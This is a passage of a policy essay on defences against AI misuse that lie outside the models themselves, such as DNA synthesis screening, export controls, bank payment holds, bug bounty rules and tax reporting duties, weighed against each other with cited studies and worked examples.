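In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should use this delay, which she called an "adaptation buffer", to build other defences. She reasoned that any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. The most advanced models may need ever larger computing clusters, but an ability that requires a world-class cluster today can often run on a good home computer a couple of years later.

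Permanently keeping a dangerous ability from spreading would therefore require controls on more and more people and machines. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She thinks such controls would be both oppressive and ineffective. She does support delaying the release of open models, and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. Roughly,

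time to spare = warning before the ability appears + delay before it spreads − time needed to build the defence

Project Glasswing was close to a trial of this idea. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. If the two models are comparable, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, defenders had a head start of about four months. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview, which would make the head start longer. Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first.

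But finding a flaw protects users only once the maker has repaired it and they have installed the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser before Mozilla's published fixes reached users. If repairing a flaw takes three months and delivering the update takes another three (invented figures), a four-month delay is too short without at least two months' warning. The hospital's old printer would presumably take much longer to repair and update than Firefox, which has a large company behind it and updates itself.

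Biological defences take even longer to put in place. Toner's examples include screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment and a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have pursued for decades. Early warning therefore matters more than the delay. In 2025 she thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly in sight, so on her account the delay began more than a year ago. The difficulty of laboratory work may have extended it, since the novices in Hong's trial gained little from AI overall.

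Toner warned that the buffers might be too short, especially if AI advanced quickly or someone found a way to make already released models more capable. The current gap makes that a serious problem for her plan, but it doesn't show that strict controls would have worked better. No government has tried such controls on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review doesn't yet cover these models either. The experts' 0.4% forecast assumes that the leading models stay closed, so anyone who relies on it has to accept a policy close to the one Toner rejects, at least for a time.

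### What safeguards cost honest users

A company looking for dangerous users has the same problem as Herley's criminal looking for profitable victims, because the people it wants to find are very rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the others. It blocks 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. These numbers are invented, but any classifier looking for something this rare will block mostly harmless conversations unless its false alarms are even rarer.

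Those innocent people will disproportionately be professionals whose questions resemble an attacker's, such as a virologist studying a dangerous disease or a tester checking a hospital's network. CAISI had to use versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. A university laboratory or a small security firm may not be able to get such versions, and would then have to rephrase its questions or go without answers.

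Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A false answer might waste weeks of a wrongdoer's time. But it would do the same to an honest researcher whom the system had misjudged, and she wouldn't know to appeal. If companies were known to do this, scientists would also have reason to distrust correct answers.

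Defenders can get round these obstacles with open-weight models, which they can run privately, adapt to their own systems and rely on not being withdrawn. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

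## Substitute barriers outside AI systems

Safeguards inside AI systems don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. But he may still have to buy DNA, move stolen money, break into software that somebody maintains or file a tax return, and other people have a chance to stop him at each of these points. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use the word *adaptation* for measures that reduce the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They divide these measures into avoidance, which makes a harmful act harder or riskier to attempt; defence, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

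Nobody had to design or run the expertise barrier. A substitute needs someone to do both, which raises four questions:

1. Does it hold against someone with expert advice? A measure that works only because offenders don't understand it will weaken along with the expertise barrier.
2. Who pays? If the cost falls on people who gain nothing from the measure, they will do as little as they can.
3. Whom does it wrongly exclude?
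4. Can anyone measure its effect?

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the buyer is. Members of the industry's main consortium have screened voluntarily for nearly 20 years at their own expense. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested how much protection this gave in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026). With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered DNA for a regulated virus and a regulated toxin, in forms anyone could legally buy. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence of authorisation, and only for the toxin.

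Several consortium members later told the researchers that they had recognised the DNA and shipped it because the order was legal, so the result, though alarming, doesn't show that 36 companies failed to recognise it. They said that a company that delays legal orders to ask questions loses customers to one that doesn't. KPMG's tax professional had given the same reason for not registering shelters. In a second test, after the police had reportedly contacted the providers, eight American companies outside the consortium all shipped without asking for authorisation.

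The test is also older than its publication date suggests. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, it covered companies' screening practices in October 2023. It left out Chinese providers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market.

France provides some evidence that a legal duty changes companies' behaviour. In 2024 it became widely known that French law already controlled some pieces of DNA from dangerous organisms. Edison and colleagues report that many more providers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools, although the same companies had earlier turned down free ones. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

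The United States now has a rule with penalties, but it applies only to buyers who receive federal money for life sciences research. The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these buyers must get synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers have to verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

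Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, gives further criticisms from American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency would get enough money for the work.

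Congress could extend the duty to screen to every supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. The idea has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of DNA synthesis companies signed an open letter in favour. Large companies that already screen would gain from a law that made their cheaper rivals do the same. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Hopkins also expects access to the American market to give foreign suppliers a reason to screen.

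Screening works fairly well against a buyer with expert advice, because it examines the order regardless of how much the buyer knows. AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that they look less familiar to the screening software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four tools that their makers had recently improved to detect such redesigns. Two reliably detected even short fragments of redesigned sequences, and upgrades improved the other two. The larger weakness seems to be that many suppliers don't have to use such tools.

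In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would then get a dangerous order filled 28% of the time, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen would succeed every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want companies and governments to make it hard for a wrongdoer to tell which supplier would let him through.

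Honest buyers lose time when a supplier has to ask their institution whether they may work with a controlled organism. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a digital token that would automate this check. A researcher's biosafety officer would approve the organism in advance, and later orders for it would go through without the supplier having to ask. This should work well at a university, but a scientist at a small start-up may have no biosafety officer. Esvelt also expects the new American policy to give existing officers much more work.

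DNA synthesis screening is easier to measure than most other substitute barriers, because researchers can place test orders and count how many companies notice. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes plans for such tests in cooperation with suppliers and law enforcement. The tests measure how many dangerous orders get through, but not how many attacks screening has prevented.

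### Precursors, exports and inspections

Chemical weapons need *precursors*, the chemicals used to make the final agent. The treaty that the OPCW oversees puts toxic chemicals and their precursors on three lists, based on how dangerous they are and how much lawful industry uses them. Governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors visit some of them. Someone with expert advice still needs the ingredients, so these controls should remain more effective than secrecy about methods as expertise becomes easier to get. But many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't just ban them, and a control works only if a seller or an official notices an odd purchase.

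The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, two years after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, so that attack isn't evidence that the treaty fails. Because such attempts are rare, the absence of a similar attack since then isn't strong evidence that the treaty works.

For biological weapons, Ouagrham-Gormley prefers export controls and inspections to new rules on AI. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that policy should target the hardest parts of a weapons programme, which are acquiring expertise and making all the stages work together. Export controls make it harder to combine the stages, because a programme that can't order what it wants has to collect equipment and materials from many sources, and these may not be compatible. Its scientists then have to do more experiments, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and can delay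 or stop the programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and she wants its members to adopt one that includes site visits. She argues that inspections can disrupt a weapons programme even if inspectors find nothing. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum's compounds, the prospect of an inspection or a police visit could be enough to make people stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks and documents. Such interruptions harm biological programmes more than others because living organisms react badly to changes in their surroundings.

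Easy access to expert advice probably affects the two measures differently. On her account, export controls work by creating problems that scientists lack the knowledge to solve, so an AI that helps solve such problems would weaken the controls too. The treaty relies on fear of discovery, which doesn't depend on the programme's skill. But the treaty binds governments, and its inspectors would have no obvious reason to visit a cult. Aum's leaders feared the police instead, because of a land deal.

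Both measures also need officials to enforce them. Ouagrham-Gormley wants more help for countries with weak export controls or none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) doubts that the authorities have the information or enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall. Nobody has a good measure of the delay that export controls cause, and the evidence comes from the same few programmes as the evidence for the expertise barrier.

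### Holding payments and refunding victims

Even a scammer with a convincing AI still has to get paid, and banks can make that harder. Britain's main banks check that the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024, banks have also been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, and they must refund most people tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half.

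British statistics separate *authorised* fraud, in which the victim makes the payment himself, from *unauthorised* fraud, in which a thief makes it. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026:

| Type | Losses | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | £316m | +22% |
| Unauthorised | £343.5m | −2% |
| Total | £659.5m | +8% |

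The number of unauthorised cases also fell, by 17%. These are the cases where identity checks should help, because a thief has to impersonate the customer. In an authorised fraud, the real customer passes every check and then sends the money to the wrong person. The split is consistent with scammers getting better at conversation while banks got better at recognising impostors, but other explanations would also fit.

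The figures don't show that the refund rule failed, because it was in force in both periods and we don't know what losses would have been without it. A refund is a remedy in Bernardi's sense, so the loss still counts as fraud after the victim gets the money back. Any preventive effect has to come from banks trying harder to stop fraud because they now bear the cost. In Ireland, losses from fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). That figure covers a different period and mix of frauds, so Ireland can't serve as a control group for Britain.

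The banks say they are paying for other companies' failures. According to their trade body's annual report, described in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), two thirds of authorised scams begin on technology platforms. The trade body wants stronger obligations on technology and telephone companies. It has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because a platform has less reason to remove fraudulent advertisements when banks pay for the losses.

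Refunds can also attract people who only pretend to be victims. In an American survey, false claims made up 4.5% of the money lost to fraud, roughly double their share a year earlier (PYMNTS, *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars*, 2026). The survey doesn't measure the effect of Britain's rule, but a bank that has to refund victims quickly will have less time to identify false claims.

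Payment holds have a different drawback, because most of the people they delay are honest. In an invented example, a bank's customers make a million payments a month, of which 200, averaging £2,000 each, go to fraudsters. The bank holds suspicious payments for a day and phones the customer. Its software flags 120 of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments, or about 10,000. Half of the 120 victims then cancel, which saves £120,000.

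The bank delayed about 167 honest payments for every fraud it stopped, and saved £12 per honest payment delayed. A day's wait costs most people nothing. But if 1 in 100 of them loses £500, perhaps because a sale falls through, those 100 people lose £50,000 in total and the net benefit falls to £70,000. If scammers also use AI to be more persuasive, and only a quarter of the victims believe the bank's warning, the hold saves £60,000 and the net benefit falls to £10,000. Making 10,000 phone calls at £5 each would cost £50,000, which would turn that benefit into a loss.

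A bank could replace these invented numbers with real ones. If it held a random half of the borderline payments and let the rest through with a warning, it would learn how many frauds the delay itself prevents.

### Adding friction on purpose

A payment hold is meant to make an easy action slightly annoying. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz sorts activities by how much stands in their way. Some happen by default, some are easy, some are legal but a nuisance, and some are crimes that governments will go to any length to stop. He argues that making an activity slightly more or less annoying can change behaviour a lot. His main example is sports betting in the United States, where participation rose sharply once people could bet on their phones.

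AI makes many tedious activities easy, including some that were safe only because they were tedious. For instance, a shop can offer generous refunds as long as asking for one is tedious enough that mostly people with a real complaint will bother. Mowshowitz thinks the answer is often to replace the lost friction with a new one, which should keep harmful conduct harder than the honest alternative and waste as little as possible. He prefers a fee to a queue because someone else receives the money, whereas time spent waiting is lost.

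*Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, William Gao's companion article to a 2026 interview, applies a similar idea to politics. Gao wants societies to reduce friction where it shuts people out, as language barriers do, and to keep it where it protects the public. He observes that AI removes practical limits on governments, such as the labour it once took to watch a population. This is a problem for several of the substitutes discussed here. A system that examines every payment, DNA order and tax return may replace one practical limit by removing another, since people's privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to examine their records.

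### Patching, safer software and bug bounties

Software companies have two main ways to compensate when skilled hackers are no longer scarce. They can repair flaws faster, or write software with fewer of them. Some programming languages, for example, rule out common memory errors that attackers have exploited for decades. Even an expert can't exploit a flaw that isn't there, so safer software passes the first test better than almost anything else. But rewriting old programs is expensive, and the company that pays for it usually isn't the one a break-in would ruin.

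Faster patching is a weaker defence, because AI can help attackers study a published fix before users install it. It also doesn't protect old equipment whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and hurried updates can break systems that hospitals depend on. Progress is at least easy to measure as the time between the discovery of a flaw and most users installing the fix.

Many companies offer a *bug bounty*, a payment to outside researchers who report a flaw. AI has made it easy to submit hundreds of worthless reports. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, recorded a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bounty in January 2026. Bounty platforms and companies have responded by making reports harder to submit. Some require a working demonstration of each flaw, some limit how many reports a newcomer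 may send, and one takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, built a mathematical model to find out whether such rules help the companies they are meant to protect. In the model, skilled researchers and criminals race to find the same serious flaws. A researcher takes part only if

expected reward − cost of searching ≥ cost of complying with the rules

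so stricter rules drive some researchers away. Criminals never send in reports, and the rules cost them nothing. The company's total cost is

damage from flaws that criminals find first + bounties paid + cost of checking reports

Stricter rules increase the first item and reduce the other two. In the main example, they cut the number of skilled researchers from about 26 to 9. Whether the company gains then depends on how much work the reports cause. (All the costs are in the model's own units.)

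| Burden of checking reports | Cost with looser rules | Cost with stricter rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

The break-even burden is about 0.21. Strict rules hurt companies with the most to lose the most. If checking costs nothing, the rules raise a company's costs by 1.18 when a successful attack does 30 units of damage, and by 11.01 when it does 100. The platform might not notice the problem, because each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and is more often the first to find a flaw. In the example, a researcher's chance of being first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, while the group as a whole finds fewer flaws.

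These results apply to a company that leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from stricter rules, since it can reduce the number of reports by lowering the bounty.

A real company can't use the model to decide what to do, for reasons that Oyama and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are meant to stop. It also assumes that criminals win most of the races. With more realistic assumptions, the break-even burden drops to between 0.03 and 0.20, so strict rules help in more cases. Researchers and criminals may also be looking for different flaws. In RAND's data, fewer than 1% of flaws were found by a second party within 90 days, though about 40% were over 14 years.

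Barriers meant to stop worthless reports can also block good ones. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty, because reviewers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack. A filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than a barrier for everyone, but it would have to recognise good reports reliably. The refundable deposit comes closer to satisfying Mowshowitz's rule about waste, because honest researchers get their money back. However, the deposit is harder for researchers without an ordinary bank account, and identity checks exclude researchers in some countries altogether.

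### Reporting duties, adviser liability and audits

Tax authorities have long relied on advisers to report suspicious schemes. KPMG broke this duty at a time when one of its own tax professionals estimated the maximum penalty at less than a tenth of the average fee of $360,000. In 2004 Congress raised the penalty for not reporting a scheme on the government's list of abusive transactions. The penalty is now $200,000 or half of the adviser's income from the scheme, whichever is more, and the share rises to three quarters if the failure was deliberate. An adviser who deliberately failed to report a scheme that earned a $360,000 fee would now face a $270,000 penalty. That is still less than the fee, so the penalty deters only in combination with other threats, such as prosecution.

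A reporting duty that applies only to advisers doesn't cover someone who designs his own tax scheme with an AI. European Union rules on cross-border tax schemes address a similar gap by requiring the taxpayer to report when there is no adviser to do it. Legally, this duty applies however much expert advice he has, but it works only if he recognises that the scheme is reportable and then reports himself. He may not learn of the duty from a model instructed only to minimise his tax.

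Making advisers liable for bad schemes has the same limit, though it will matter as long as taxpayers need a professional's signature to avoid penalties. It also affects honest clients, because an adviser who fears liability may turn away unusual but lawful cases or charge more for them. Legislators could make AI companies liable as well, but with an open-weight model there may be nobody able to refuse or report the request.

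Auditors can use AI too. The tax authority could use it to search for known schemes in returns that no human has time to examine. The models that Blair-Stanek's team tested aren't good enough to do this unsupervised, since each accepted at least a third of the schemes that couldn't work. Better models should miss less, but they will still flag some honest taxpayers, who then have to pay for a defence.

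With tax audits, unlike the other substitutes here, authorities can estimate how much evasion their usual methods miss by examining a random sample of returns. Doing this before and after introducing AI would measure its effect directly, although even a careful auditor can overlook the most elaborate schemes.

### Where defences belong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or phishing, but an email provider can see that it is going to thousands of strangers, and a bank can see where the money goes. Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions on a model also block its good uses, so a society that adapts well can let more people use AI freely at an acceptable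 risk.

Amodei in effect replies that this doesn't work for biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he supports better outbreak detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines, but doesn't expect too much from them. A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they react extremely fast, much of the damage will be done before their measures take effect. He therefore thinks preventive safeguards have to be the main line of defence for now.

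Each side is right about the harm it has most in mind. Fraud leaves time for defences that act late, because a bank can refund a victim and one stolen payment doesn't produce others, but a pandemic doesn't leave that time. However, Amodei's argument is about defences that act after an attack, and many defences outside the model act before it. DNA screening is one of them, and he signed the letter in favour of making it compulsory. Stockpiled masks and clean air in public buildings can also be in place before an outbreak begins.

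People still disagree about what to do while these measures are incomplete. American screening rules won't take full effect until October 2027, and even then they won't cover private buyers. Amodei would rely on safeguards in the meantime, which is reasonable as long as the models most capable in biology stay closed. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context seems decisive, because a harmful request and a harmless one can have identical wording.

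| Field and measure | Holds against expert advice? | Who pays? | Wrongly excluded | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: DNA screening | Mostly, where suppliers have to screen | Suppliers, biosafety officers, government | Researchers without an institution | Yes, with test orders |
| Biology: export controls and inspections | Inspections better than export controls | Governments, exporters | Honest laboratories in restricted countries | Poorly |
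| Chemistry: precursor controls | Fairly well, for listed chemicals | Industry, governments | Small lawful buyers | Poorly |
| Fraud: payment holds, identity checks, refunds | Weakly, if the victim trusts the scammer | Banks, delayed customers | Honest payers, people without documents | Yes, though Britain's figures don't isolate the effect |
| Exploits: patching, safer software, bounties | Safer software does, patching only if it is fast | Software makers and users | Owners of old equipment, some skilled researchers | Partly |
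| Regulatory evasion: reporting, liability, audit | Audit may, adviser duties don't if there is no adviser | Advisers, taxpayers, tax authorities | Honest taxpayers with unusual affairs | Yes, with random audits |
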